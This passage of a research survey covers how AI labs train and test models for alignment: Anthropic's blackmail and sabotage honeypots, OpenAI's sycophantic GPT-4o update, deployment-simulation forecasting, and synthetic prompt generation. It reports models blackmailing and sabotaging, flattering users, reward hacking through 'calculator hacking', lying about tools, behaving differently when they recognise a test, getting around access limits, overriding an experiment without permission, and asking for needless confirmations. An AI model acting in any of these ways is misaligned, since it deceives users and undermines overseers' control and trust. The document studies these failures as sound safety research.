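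### Falling back on pretraining

Pretraining text includes a lot of science fiction, much of it about threatened AIs that turn on people. Kutasov and colleagues suspect that Claude, lacking guidance from safety training, treated the test as the opening of such a story and continued it as those stories usually go.

They tested this by changing the AI's name. In a scenario about sabotaging cancer research, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved considerably more often under randomly chosen names than when the prompt called it Claude, although the rate was still high under its own name. Some of the safety training had apparently become attached to a character called Claude. But if few safety prompts gave the assistant another name, that would also be a gap in the prompts, and it could produce the same pattern without pretraining being involved.

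A second test changed the model's expectations directly. The team trained a base model on 14 million tokens of stories about AIs that behave as recommended by Anthropic's constitution, which describes the character and priorities Anthropic wants Claude to have. The stories were not based on blackmail or the other test scenarios. After the same general chat training, this model misbehaved significantly less than one that had not been trained on the stories. Training on a much larger set of stories and documents about the constitution reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%.

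So pretraining-style text can change behavior in these tests. *Alignment Pretraining* supports this with a more controlled experiment, in which researchers trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch. The models answered multiple-choice questions about what an AI would do in a high-stakes situation:

| AI-related text in pretraining | Misaligned choices |
|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% |
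| Most discussion of AI removed | 31% |
| About 1% added text on misbehaving AIs | 51% |
| About 1% added text on well-behaved AIs | 9% |

The benefit of the last kind of text lasted through post-training. With a system prompt asking for helpful, honest and harmless behavior, the model trained on it chose the misaligned option 9% of the time, against 34% for the model trained on ordinary text. But the model trained on extra text about misbehaving AIs also did better than the one trained on ordinary text. That result is hard to square with *Alignment Pretraining* if the idea is that models simply revert to behaving like the AIs in their training text.

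OpenAI found something similar when it used 340 million tokens of these documents. After reasoning training, models trained on documents about good AIs, bad AIs or neither showed no clear difference in its agentic tests. On the blackmail test, the model trained on documents about good AIs did best, but the one trained on documents about bad AIs still did better than the one trained on neither. OpenAI suggests that both sets may have helped by making alignment more salient. However, its models had no safety training, so the experiment didn't replicate Anthropic's pipeline.

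A small amount of conflicting fine-tuning data can undo much of the effect of earlier training. In the trading-ship experiments of Baines and colleagues, a model that had read extensively about the fictional charter chose the charter's option 90% of the time when its fine-tuning examples were consistent with both the charter and profit-seeking. When the researchers replaced 164 of the 8,192 examples (2%) with ones that favored profit over the charter, the figure fell to 13%. Both versions endorsed the charter about equally in chat. Developers who find a gap in their safety prompts therefore can't assume that the rest of their training data is harmless.

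### Changing the responses

Anthropic first tried supplying the missing prompts. It had Claude generate tens of thousands of scenarios resembling the tests, each giving the model a strong goal and an unethical way to achieve it, such as sabotaging a rival AI's work. Researchers call such scenarios honeypots. The team trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 transcripts in which a language-model judge had confirmed that the AI resisted the temptation.

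Training on thousands of examples of the right action, in tool-use prompts much like the tests themselves, lowered the average misalignment rate on three tests (blackmail, sabotaging research, and framing someone for a crime) only from 22% to 15%. If a shortage of such prompts had been the whole problem, the rate should have fallen much further.

The team then kept the same kind of scenario but changed how it generated the responses. It added instructions to the system prompt, for example to oppose deception, admit uncertainty and let humans make the final decision, then removed those instructions before training. The AI behaved well in both sets of transcripts, but the new responses included more of its reasons for doing so. In one original response, an AI responsible for repairing fishing boats mostly discusses the risks of a competitor's methods. It notes that staff have suggested sabotaging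 the competitor, and says only briefly, at the end, that it won't. In one new response, an AI reasons that altering performance data would be falsifying records. It plans to say openly that the comparison is unfair and to raise the matter through proper channels. Training on responses like these reduced the rate to about 3%.

The last dataset, which Anthropic calls "difficult advice", does not resemble the tests. The user faces the dilemma, and Claude only gives advice. In one example, a security architect for a power grid says automated defenses need human approval to affect more than 10% of the network. Attackers are exploiting the delay, and the architect asks what higher limit to set. Claude declines to name a number, asks what caused an earlier automated outage, and suggests letting the system take easily reversible steps immediately while people approve the riskier ones. Claude has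 no tools in this conversation, and nobody is threatening to replace it.

The results for Sonnet 4 were as follows.

| Training data | Tokens | Misalignment rate |
|---|---|---|
| No extra training | – | 22% |
| Near-test scenarios, plain good behavior | 30 million | 15% |
| Near-test scenarios, responses with ethical reasons | 29 million | about 3% |
| The same, larger set | 85 million | about 1% |
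| Users' dilemmas | 3 million | about 1% |
| Users' dilemmas, without rewriting the prompts | – | 2% |
| Users' dilemmas, without rewriting the responses | – | 19% |

Training on three million tokens of advice worked as well as training on 85 million tokens of scenarios similar to the test. The last two rows each show the result of leaving out one step of the process that produced the advice dataset. Claude normally reviewed and rewrote each prompt, and later rewrote each response to fit the relevant part of the constitution. Skipping the prompt review and rewrite made no clear difference, since 2% is within the margin of error. Skipping the response rewrite left the model almost as badly behaved as before any extra training.

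The team left out only a round of editing, so this result doesn't show that prompts hardly matter. The unedited prompts were still difficult dilemmas that Claude had written to test particular principles in the constitution. Measuring how much the choice of prompts mattered would require pairing the same careful responses with ordinary requests. Kutasov and colleagues also mention a result that suggests that prompts do matter. Training reduced misalignment more when they made the prompts harsher by putting a system prompt telling the model to "stop at nothing" in front of well-behaved responses.

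### Tools that nobody needed

The later part of the post contains the most direct test of whether missing tools mattered. Anthropic's existing reinforcement learning environments for safety covered varied topics, but most consisted of a harmful request, or an attempt to get around the model's safeguards, with little or no system prompt. The team added tool definitions and wrote longer, more varied system prompts, some describing circumstances in which helping might seem acceptable, but left the user's messages unchanged. The tools were never useful for the request, and every conversation included a person.

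Mixing these versions with the plain ones made scores on the honeypot tests improve faster. The post's introduction says this "substantially" reduced misalignment, but the section on the experiment calls the effect "small but significant", which is probably the safer description. The team changed the tools and the system prompts together, so either could account for most of the benefit.

The result is interesting even if the effect is small, because the new environments kept the same requests and changed only the situation around them. Counting topics would have shown no difference between the old and new environments. Some of the benefit carried over to tests in which the model had to act through tools.

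### Why prompts close to the test generalized worse

Anthropic also ran an older version of its automated alignment assessment, which covers a wider range of failures than the three honeypot tests. Training on the near-test scenarios brought no such improvement on this assessment. The model trained on the advice dataset had the best overall score for misaligned behavior, even though that dataset was small and less like the honeypots.

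Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5 are the only released models that Anthropic trained on scenarios close to the test. Sonnet 4.5 almost never blackmailed anyone in the original test, but in unfamiliar situations it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had no such training. Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5 also differ in other ways, so this comparison is only suggestive.

Some of the low score may have come from the model recognizing the test. Anthropic had earlier asked Claude Opus 4 to consider whether the blackmail scenario was real. Opus 4 blackmailed Kyle in 55.1% of the runs where it wrote that the scenario was real and in 6.5% of the runs where it wrote that the scenario was a test. Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 system card* reports that internal signals associated with fake or suspicious content grew stronger on honeypot prompts during training. When researchers suppressed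 the signals associated with being tested, misbehavior sometimes increased but never exceeded the level of Sonnet 4 or Opus 4.1, so the improvement was partly real, though the test exaggerated it.

For Opus 4.5, Anthropic replaced honeypot-like prompts with requests from users facing dilemmas. The model also became more likely during training to remark that it was being tested, reaching about the same level as Sonnet 4.5, possibly because the training encouraged it to think about why a user might be asking. Suppressing the signals related to recognizing tests affected its behavior less than Sonnet 4.5's. Even so, Anthropic no longer treats these scenarios as its main evidence on the risk. Tests built from real traffic may be harder for a model to recognize.

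Results from outside Anthropic also suggest that doing well on the published scenarios proves little. *Narration-of-Thought* (2026) reran the blackmail and corporate espionage scenarios on four newer models, and none took the harmful action, although there were only three runs per condition. The paper attributes this to how long the scenarios have been public. One of the four models, GPT-5.4 nano, misbehaved in 18.5% of runs on *AM-Bench* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a set of 35 new scenarios in seven industries. The new scenarios cover other kinds of misconduct, so the two results aren't strictly comparable, but they are what one would expect if training had covered the published tests better than the wider problem.

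On the same benchmark, Claude Sonnet 4.5 misbehaved in 7.0% of runs and its successor, Sonnet 4.6, in 0.2%. That fits Anthropic's account of its better training data. Yet Sonnet 4.6 often overstepped in one scenario from *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes et al., 2026), in which it worked as a research agent at an AI company and had objected to an experiment. In 11 of 20 runs, it blocked or altered the experiment without permission, though it always told the team. The researchers had searched for scenarios that would produce such failures, so the rate doesn't estimate how often they happen in practice.

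### How much the missing prompts explain

The evidence moderately supports the claim that a shortage of tool-use prompts allowed the failure. Anthropic's safety data contained very few of them, its existing training barely affected the problem, and adding tools helped a little, even when they were useless. The evidence that more tool-use prompts were the solution is much weaker. Training on thousands of them, paired with plain good behavior, left the failure rate at 15%, while training on a small set of conversations about other people's dilemmas reduced it to about 1%.

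Experiments on other companies' models also show that chat training can improve behavior in tool use. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained two Qwen models on documents explaining a set of principles, then on single-turn conversations that applied those principles but contained no tool use. Misalignment on agentic tests of the same kind fell from 68% to 5% in one model and from 54% to 7% in the other. Training without the documents, on conversations that included written reasoning, lowered the rates to 48% and 14%. With enough of those conversations, the second model's rate fell close to zero.

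If chat can do this, Claude 4's chat prompts must have lacked something besides tools. Most of the reinforcement learning environments that Kutasov and colleagues describe contained a harmful request, which the model could learn to refuse. In the blackmail scenario, the temptation came from the model's assigned goal and from information it happened to find, so there was no harmful request to refuse. The advice dataset is closer to that scenario than it looks, because in each conversation someone can achieve a reasonable goal by breaking a rule. On this reading, the gap in the prompts concerned the type of dilemma more than the lack of tools.

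Adding prompts of the right type was not enough without good responses. The same dilemmas with unrewritten responses left the misalignment rate at 19%. A useful next experiment would be to rewrite the responses to Anthropic's old chat prompts with the same care. If misalignment then fell to 1% or 2%, the old prompts would have needed little change.

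## GPT-4o and GPT-5: hand-picked test prompts compared with real conversations

Claude's blackmail appeared in scenarios built to provoke it, and Anthropic knew of no case in ordinary use. In April 2025, by contrast, OpenAI's tests did not stop the release of a flawed update to GPT-4o, and ordinary users noticed the flaw within days.

### The update that flattered users

GPT-4o was then the default model in ChatGPT, and about 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. OpenAI rolled out the update on 24 and 25 April, and it made the model sycophantic, telling people what they wanted to hear. VentureBeat (2025) described the model uncritically praising almost any idea and even supporting delusions. OpenAI changed the system prompt late on 27 April to limit the damage and began restoring the previous version the next day.

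A longer account, OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), describes the checks before release and why they let the update through.

| Check | What it covered | Why it didn't stop the release |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed test sets | Math, coding, chat, personality, general usefulness | Results were generally good |
| Safety tests | Mostly malicious users, plus topics such as suicide and health | None tracked sycophancy |
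| Hands-on testing by staff | How the model felt to use | Some testers found it slightly off, but OpenAI put more weight on users' reactions |
| Trial with a small number of users | Thumbs up or down, side-by-side preferences, usage | Users seemed to like it |

This was partly a gap in coverage. Staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy for some time, but no release test measured it. OpenAI also acknowledged that people were asking ChatGPT for deeply personal advice more than they had a year earlier, and that it hadn't made this use a primary focus.

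The trial lacked a measure that counted flattery as a fault. Its prompts were real, since the people in it were using ChatGPT for their own purposes, so missing prompts don't explain why it failed. If people tend to give flattering answers a thumbs up, a larger trial would only have confirmed more precisely that they liked the update.

OpenAI believes that several changes, which had each looked beneficial alone, together weakened the main reward signal that had been limiting sycophancy. One of these changes was an added reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down data from ChatGPT. This was an early assessment, and OpenAI didn't publish an experiment separating the effects of the changes.

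A made-up example shows how a new reward can change a model's behavior without any change in the prompts. Suppose the main signal gives an honest reply 0.8 and a flattering one 0.6, while user feedback gives them 0.5 and 0.9. If feedback has weight $w$ and the main signal has weight $1-w$, training favors the flattering reply when

$$0.6(1-w)+0.9w \;>\; 0.8(1-w)+0.5w,$$

which holds for any $w$ above one third. More prompts with the same scores would teach the same preference.

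OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests and to let problems with a model's behavior block a launch, even when user trials look good.

### Replaying conversations with a new model

A test for sycophancy should help to catch the next sycophantic model, but it won't reveal a failure that nobody has thought of. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, tested a method that relies less on guessing what will go wrong. The researchers work at OpenAI, and their method has five steps:

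1. Pick user messages at random from recent conversations with the current model, and keep each conversation up to that message.
2. Have the new model write the next reply.
3. Run an automated audit of the replies to look for new kinds of misbehavior.
4. Add any new kinds to the list of known ones, fix the grading instructions, and count how often each kind occurs.
5. After release, grade real conversations with the new model in the same way and compare the rates.

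If 20 of 100,000 regenerated replies contain harassment, for example, the forecast is 20 per 100,000.

The study used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, about 700,000 with GPT-5.4 and about 200,000 each with GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. All came from users who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. The researchers excluded business accounts, API traffic, coding agents and conversations with attached files, so the results mainly describe ordinary chat. For GPT-5.4, they forecast the rates of 20 kinds of misbehavior. Eleven were disallowed content, such as hate or unsafe advice about self-harm, and nine were misaligned actions, such as lying about tool use. GPT-5 Thinking graded the replies.

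The new model writes only one reply, so the earlier turns come from a conversation the old model helped shape. Simulating several turns brought no meaningful improvement in preliminary experiments. Doing so might matter more for sycophancy, because OpenAI said it had not fully accounted for how people's interactions with ChatGPT evolve over time in the GPT-4o update.

### Random prompts and difficult ones

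Williams and colleagues compared their forecasts with results from Challenging Prompts, a test that OpenAI already used in its safety reports. Both sets of prompts came from real users. The main difference was that OpenAI chose the prompts for the forecasts at random and those for Challenging Prompts because earlier models had misbehaved on them. The comparison provides little evidence about whether people are good at writing test prompts, because the researchers didn't forecast rates from handwritten ones.

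The comparison covered nine kinds of disallowed content over three releases, from GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.4. In 13 cases, the real rate rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5. The simulation gave the right direction in 12 of them (92%) and Challenging Prompts in seven (54%). With smaller changes included, the simulation was right in 20 of 27 cases and Challenging Prompts in 16.

Three of the six misses for Challenging Prompts concerned extremism. None of the models gave an unsafe response to those prompts, so the test couldn't predict a direction. Excluding extremism, the simulation was right in nine of ten cases and Challenging Prompts in seven, a much narrower lead on a small sample.

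Difficult prompts can point the wrong way even when they do produce failures. When GPT-5.1 replaced GPT-5, unsafe responses about violent wrongdoing rose from 1.8% to 4.1% on Challenging Prompts but fell from 35.2 to 19.7 per 100,000 in real use. Both results can be right. Let $f(x)$ be the probability that a model misbehaves on prompt $x$, let $p(x)$ be that prompt's share of real use, and let $q(x)$ be its share of the difficult set. The two rates are

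$$\sum_x p(x)\,f(x) \qquad\text{and}\qquad \sum_x q(x)\,f(x).$$

A new model can do better on the ordinary prompts that dominate the first sum and worse on the difficult ones that dominate the second.

A difficult set of prompts can also become too easy for newer models. GPT-5.4 gave no unsafe responses to the Challenging Prompts about non-violent wrongdoing, and an estimate based on that result was 0.7 unsafe responses per 100,000. The actual rate was 11.4, and the simulation had forecast 12.0. OpenAI had chosen prompts that earlier models had answered unsafely, so a newer model could do well on them and still fail on others.

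### Calculator hacking

The method's most interesting success was finding that GPT-5.1 sometimes used its web browser tool as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search, a failure few people would have thought to test for. OpenAI calls this calculator hacking and regards it as a form of reward hacking, in which a model learns to earn reward in a way its developers didn't intend. According to OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), calculator hacking had the highest rate of any misaligned behavior in the releases studied.

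After OpenAI released GPT-5.1, the researchers ran their automated audit on a simulation of its deployment and found that the audit would have caught the behavior before release. The older model's replies didn't need to contain the behavior, because the new model produced it in response to old prompts. A test collection could easily include prompts that call for arithmetic and still miss the problem if it checked only the answers.

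This is a single, fairly common failure found in a retrospective study, and Williams and colleagues call it limited evidence that the audit would catch others. Their audit of real GPT-5.4 conversations found no new kind of misalignment. They conclude that any new kind probably occurred at a rate no higher than about 3 in 100,000, but this assumes the audit catches every behavior that appears at least ten times in the sample.

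Calculator hacking also had the largest error in the GPT-5.4 forecasts. The actual rate was 35.2 per 100,000, about 21 times the forecast of 1.7. The forecast was a drop from GPT-5.2's rate of 11.0, but the rate roughly tripled.

### Forecasts compared with assuming no change

The simplest forecast is that a new model will misbehave as often as the last one. Across the 20 categories for GPT-5.4, the simulation was no more accurate overall than this forecast. The table shows some of the simulation's best and worst forecasts, as rates per 100,000 replies.

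| Behavior | GPT-5.2, actual | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Needless requests for confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Encouraging emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| Presenting made-up facts as true | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The researchers scored each forecast by the probability it gave to the observed number of failures. The simulation did better in 11 of the 20 categories, but its average score was slightly worse. A statistical test gave p = 0.66, meaning that chance alone would produce a result at least this favorable to the simulation about two thirds of the time. The simulation lost the most on made-up facts but gained almost as much on lying about tools. Its second-largest loss was on calculator hacking. Even without that category,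 the simulation would only have about matched the other method.

The simulation was closer than the no-change forecast in eight of the 11 categories whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but in only three of the other nine. A developer finds out only after release which categories changed that much. The simulation also missed increases in the two categories closest to the GPT-4o problem. Emotional reliance rose to two and a half times its previous rate. Replies that reinforced delusional, manic or paranoid beliefs rose from 3.5 to 5.2 per 100,000, while the simulation had forecast 3.1.

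OpenAI registered its first GPT-5.4 forecasts before the release, and they didn't beat either alternative by a statistically significant margin. The researchers then improved the simulation and registered new forecasts after the release but before looking at the outcomes. These beat Challenging Prompts (p = 0.006), but correcting an error in the Challenging Prompts estimates later weakened the result to p = 0.047. The researchers made this correction after seeing the outcomes, so they don't treat the final figure as confirmation.

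The largest errors came mainly from the replay method, not from the old prompts. When Williams and colleagues replayed GPT-5.4's own conversations with GPT-5.4, the results often failed to match the real rates. They suspect this was because they had sampled replies through different software from the one ChatGPT used. With a perfect replay, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5, so the previous model's prompts were a reasonable substitute for the new model's within one product and over a few months. The median error across all the GPT-5 releases studied was a factor of 1.5, much smaller than the error for calculator hacking.

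OpenAI now reports simulation results alongside those from Challenging Prompts. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) gives median errors of 1.2 for disallowed content and 1.5 for misaligned behavior in simulations that replayed GPT-5.5's conversations. However, OpenAI had changed the simulation so much that it couldn't fairly check its earlier forecasts for GPT-5.5. Developers need that check after release to know how far to trust the forecasts. The simulation of GPT-5.6 Sol showed no calculator hacking, but this is reassuring only if OpenAI has fixed whatever hid most of GPT-5.4's calculator hacking.

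### Rare failures and new uses

A random sample contains few rare events, and OpenAI says the method can't be expected to measure behavior that occurs in fewer than one in 200,000 messages. ChatGPT users sent roughly 2.6 billion messages a day in June 2025, so a failure at that threshold would have occurred about 13,000 times a day. A catastrophic failure that happens once in ten million conversations would probably not appear in a sample of a million.

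One possible remedy is to sample risky conversations more heavily and then correct for this when estimating the overall rate. Suppose a classifier flags 1% of conversations as risky, and a developer draws half the sample from them. Each risky conversation in the sample then counts for $0.01/0.5 = 1/50$ of its normal weight in the estimate. OpenAI has described a method called LASER that combines classifiers with reasoning models to find conversations worth evaluating. Such methods help only if the classifier flags the conversations in which the model might fail.

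Researchers can't learn how people use a new feature by sampling conversations from before it existed, whatever sampling method they use. Williams and colleagues warn that their results, which all come from one series of models, don't show that the method would still work if a model's capabilities changed suddenly.

### Coding agents and recognizable tests

Another advantage of real conversations is that models seldom mistake them for tests. When asked to classify records of its own work, GPT-5.2 labeled 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of simulated ones as tests. For conventional tests, including coding problems and scenarios designed to reveal scheming, the figure was at least 98.9%.

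Replays are harder to keep realistic when the model uses tools. A coding agent may make hundreds of tool calls that depend on files or websites as they were at the time, and letting an unreleased model act on live systems could cause the harm the test is meant to predict. Williams and colleagues therefore had another language model imitate the tools' responses. They gave it the original conversation, a copy of the code from that time, examples of past tool responses, and read-only access to online services. They then showed GPT-5.4 pairs of real and simulated sessions and asked it to pick the real one. It chose the simulated session 49.5% of the time, compared with 11.6% without the extra material and the 50% expected for a perfect imitation.

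OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) compares GPT-6 Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol using both purpose-built tests and replayed coding tasks from OpenAI's own staff.

| Behavior | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Attacking off-limits systems during extremely hard hacking tasks | 55.4% | 0% |
| Trying to get around an access restriction | 64% | 19% |
| Following improper instructions on a message board for agents | 52% | 0% |
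| Serious misbehavior in 54,218 replayed tasks | 0.135% | 0.063% |

In two of the purpose-built tests, the failures disappeared. In the replayed tasks, serious misbehavior fell by about half, from 73 cases to 34, and Astra searched for credentials more often than Sol. These results are compatible because the purpose-built tests concentrate on a few specific temptations. But someone who saw only those tests would probably expect a larger improvement in everyday work than the replayed tasks suggest.

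The replays may also be getting easier for models to recognize. Astra's written reasoning showed signs that it suspected a test in 9.6% of the replayed tasks, compared with 2.8% for Sol and 0.76% in the original sessions, which came from several models. When OpenAI counted only tasks in which neither model showed such signs, Astra still had about 57% fewer serious cases than Sol. This is some reassurance, but a model can suspect a test without writing it down.

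### What outsiders can learn from WildChat

Outside researchers can't sample OpenAI's private conversations, so Williams and colleagues also tried the method on WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations. Its users got free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in 2023 and 2024 and agreed to have their conversations published. The OpenAI team regenerated the last reply in 100,000 of these conversations with each of GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. Forecasts from WildChat differed from the real rates by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for forecasts from recent private data.

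Suppose an outsider using WildChat forecasts 10 failures per 100,000 replies. If the forecast is off by the average factor, the true rate is about 4 or about 24. If the same forecast came from private data, the true rate would be about 6 or about 18. WildChat is good enough to tell common failures from rare ones, but less useful for choosing between similar models. Forecasts based on it correctly predicted which of two GPT-5 models would do better 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

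The data worked better for chat than for tool use. Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, found that WildChat prompts elicited calculator hacking from GPT-5.1 at about the rate seen in real use. But they report errors about 37 times larger in the six categories most connected to agents than in the others. This is hard to reconcile with their average error of 3.6 across all the misalignment categories, so a few extreme cases probably dominate the 37-fold figure. WildChat's conversations are also short. About two thirds of those sampled had at most two user messages, and 3% contained only a greeting.

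Sheahan and Carroll also used WildChat to compare 15 models from four companies, with GPT-5.4 Thinking as the judge. Eleven of these models also appeared in published results from Petri, Anthropic's tool for generating synthetic test conversations, and the two rankings of those 11 were almost identical (rank correlation 0.97). This is surprising because Petri is designed to elicit rare and serious misbehavior, while WildChat's prompts are everyday ones. Both rankings may mostly reflect how good a model is in general. The judge might have favored OpenAI's models, and repeating the comparison with another OpenAI model as judge doesn't rule that out.

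Outsiders can therefore make rough estimates for chat without a company's cooperation, but they can't check how accurate those estimates are. OpenAI could measure the errors in estimates based on WildChat only because it had the private data. The errors could be larger for other companies' models, especially since WildChat's users were talking to OpenAI's models.

### Choosing prompts for training

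These experiments tested models but didn't train them on the sampled conversations, so any lesson for training is an inference. A random sample consists mostly of ordinary prompts, which makes it good for estimating rates but inefficient for correcting failures. At GPT-5.4's rates, 10,000 random prompts would produce about 32 replies that present made-up facts as true, the most common of the 20 failures. They would probably produce no unsafe advice about self-harm, which occurred at a rate of 3.7 per 100,000 replies.

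For training, it makes sense to choose prompts on which the model fails, as OpenAI did when it built Challenging Prompts. Such prompts are a poor guide to how often the model fails in real conversations, but they would give it more chances to learn. A developer could use a random sample to find failures, train on prompts that trigger them, and then draw a new random sample to see whether behavior improved in ordinary use. Testing on the training prompts could show little more than that the model had learned those cases.

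Prompts copied from logs also need a realistic setting. Calculator hacking appeared in the GPT-5.4 simulation at about a twentieth of its real rate, mainly because the replay didn't match ChatGPT closely enough. Training in the same replay would have given the model few chances to unlearn the behavior.

Training on prompts from real conversations can still teach a model the wrong behavior if the reward is wrong. The thumbs-up and thumbs-down data used in the GPT-4o update came from people using ChatGPT, and more of it would probably have made the model flatter them more.

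## Self-Instruct: a model writes new tasks from 175 examples

Sampling real conversations requires a product that many people use. University researchers in 2022 had no such product, and OpenAI kept its customers' prompts private. Wang, Kordi and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Instruct*, therefore had GPT-3 write prompts itself, starting from 175 tasks that the researchers and their labmates had made up. (A different Wang led the survey *Aligning Large Language Models with Human*.)

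### One instruction's path through the loop

Each of the 175 seed tasks has an instruction and one worked example, which includes a correct output and, if the task needs one, an input. Twenty-five are classification tasks, which have a small set of possible answers. The seeds form the starting pool, and the loop adds to it in four steps.

1. A program draws eight instructions from the pool, six by people and two that GPT-3 wrote in earlier rounds. It lists them as Task 1 to Task 8 and ends with "Task 9:", so that GPT-3 continues the list. Suppose GPT-3 writes "Decide whether the following message to a landlord is polite or rude."
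2. GPT-3 decides whether this is a classification task, after reading 31 seed instructions with the right answer marked. Here it is, because there are only two possible answers.
3. GPT-3 writes worked examples. For most tasks it writes the input and then the output. For classification it starts from the answer, so it might take "rude" and write "Fix the heater today or I stop paying rent." The researchers chose this order because GPT-3 otherwise favored one answer. For a task about detecting grammatical errors, it usually wrote correct sentences.
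4. The program filters out faulty examples and instructions too similar to ones already in the pool.

The similarity filter uses ROUGE-L, a measure of word overlap. Take two instructions of $m$ and $n$ words, and let $L$ be the length of the longest sequence of words that appears in both in the same order, with gaps allowed. The score is

$$\frac{2L}{m+n}.$$

A new instruction joins the pool only if it scores below 0.7 against every instruction already there. Suppose the landlord instruction passes, and GPT-3 later writes "Decide whether the following message to a teacher is polite or rude." Both have 12 words and share 11 in order, so the score is $22/24\approx0.92$ and the program rejects the second one. "Is this note to my landlord courteous?" shares only "to" and "landlord" in order with the first. It scores $4/19\approx0.21$, so the program accepts it, although the task is nearly the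 same.

The program also drops instructions that contain words such as "image", "picture" or "graph", since GPT-3 handled only text.

### What GPT-3 produced in 2022

The loop produced 52,445 instructions and 82,439 worked examples for about $600. One of the researchers checked 200 instructions with one example each. The instruction described a valid task in 92% of cases, the input was appropriate in 79%, and the output was correct in 58%. All three were right in 54%. A prompt includes both the instruction and its input, so at most 79% of the sampled prompts were sound.

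To gauge variety, Wang and colleagues used a parser to find each instruction's main verb and its object. About half of the instructions, 26,559, had such a pair. The 20 most common verbs, each with its four most common objects, accounted for 14% of the whole set. Wang and colleagues take this as a sign of variety, and no single task dominates. But those 80 or so pairs make up more than a quarter of the instructions in which the parser found a verb and object.

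The researchers then fine-tuned GPT-3 on its own output and tested it on 119 research tasks that it hadn't trained on. Its score, which measured word overlap with reference answers, rose from 6.8 to 39.9. An early version of InstructGPT scored less than a point higher, at 40.8, even though Self-Instruct started from only 175 human-written examples.

The variety of the prompts probably explains only a small part of this gain. The untrained model tended to produce irrelevant, repetitive text and run on past the answer, which a modest amount of training can correct. The improvement leveled off after a few hundred instructions on the research tasks, and nearly leveled off after 16,000 on 252 requests closer to everyday use. At that point, better responses helped more than additional instructions. When a stronger model rewrote the outputs for the same prompts, results on the 252 requests improved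 by about 10%.

### What the loop leaves out

GPT-3 extends a list of tasks with likely continuations, which depend strongly on the seed examples. Wang and colleagues note that coding tasks among the examples make further coding tasks more likely. They also warn that the method may help least with uncommon requests, because language models do best on what appears often in their training text.

Suppose one in 10,000 user prompts asks for a particular task, but GPT-3 writes that task only once in a million attempts. A random sample of 52,000 real prompts would almost certainly include it, while 52,000 attempts by GPT-3 would have only about a 5% chance of doing so. Filtering out repeats gives unusual tasks a larger share of the pool, but it doesn't make GPT-3 more likely to write them.

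Comparing word overlap also can't distinguish between situations, so the program would reject a second "Summarize this email" even if it was meant for an assistant that can send mail. The format has no place for tools or earlier conversation turns anyway. Excluding tasks that mention images made sense for GPT-3 but would leave a gap in a collection for today's assistants.

No step tests the trained model, so a task enters the pool if its wording is new enough, even if the model already handles it perfectly or always fails at it. Later methods address this by searching for prompts on which the model does badly.

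### Magpie: prompts from an empty user turn

A chat model reads a conversation as one long text with markers showing whose turn it is. For *MAGPIE*, Xu and colleagues gave Llama 3 only the marker that opens the user's turn and let it continue. It wrote a request like one a user might send, and they then had it answer. They repeated this about four million times, with no seed tasks.

Xu and colleagues compared Magpie with Self-Instruct by having the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 produce 100,000 examples with each method, then fine-tuning the same base model on each set. On AlpacaEval 2, where a GPT model acts as judge, the model trained on Magpie's examples had a length-corrected win rate of 46.8% against the official Llama 3 chat model, compared with 17.9% for the one trained on Self-Instruct's examples. They found that patterns in the seed tasks limited most of the Self-Instruct instructions.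 But the two methods also produce responses differently, so the prompts may not account for the whole gap.

To measure coverage, the team computed an embedding of each prompt and used t-SNE to flatten the embeddings into a two-dimensional map. A sample of 10,000 Magpie prompts covered the whole area occupied by samples from three older synthetic collections. This is weak evidence of broad coverage, because flattening hundreds of dimensions into two loses a lot of detail and the three older collections were also written largely by models.

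The counts by task and by type of harm are more informative. Llama 3 itself labeled over half of the prompts as seeking information. The researchers say the mix of tasks matches what people ask for, but a count that used different categories found that only 24% of ChatGPT messages in mid-2025 sought information.

An automatic safety classifier flagged fewer than 1% of the conversations as potentially harmful. Of the million conversations from the larger Llama 3 model, it labeled about 40 (0.004%) as suicide and self-harm. Self-harm requests made up about 0.05% of WildChat, but that figure comes from a different classifier, so the comparison is rough. A low rate of harmful content is reassuring in examples that a model will imitate, but it also means that the collection has very few examples of how to respond to people in danger. The fine-tuned model refused 80% of attempts to get around its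 safety training, compared with 93% for the official model, which had far more training of other kinds.

Barbero, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting alignment data in open models*, investigated where such prompts come from. They used OLMo 2, an earlier model in the Olmo family, because its training data is public. They generated a million samples much as Magpie does and found the closest match to each among the model's 939,000 fine-tuning examples. Many samples were copies or near-copies. The model was more likely to reproduce fine-tuning examples that resembled its earlier training text or appeared in several versions.

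So a method without seeds still depends on the prompt collection that the model's developers used. Barbero and colleagues also trained a new model on about 930,000 of the generated examples. On most tests, it roughly matched a model trained on the original data, but it scored 50% instead of 66% on a test of following precise instructions. They suspect that the generated set had too few examples of such instructions.

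### GenQA: prompts from lists of topics

In *GenQA*, Chen, Qadri and colleagues (2024) gave GPT-3.5 an empty prompt, but only 15% of two million outputs were unique. They got much more variety by having a model write a list and then choose from it.

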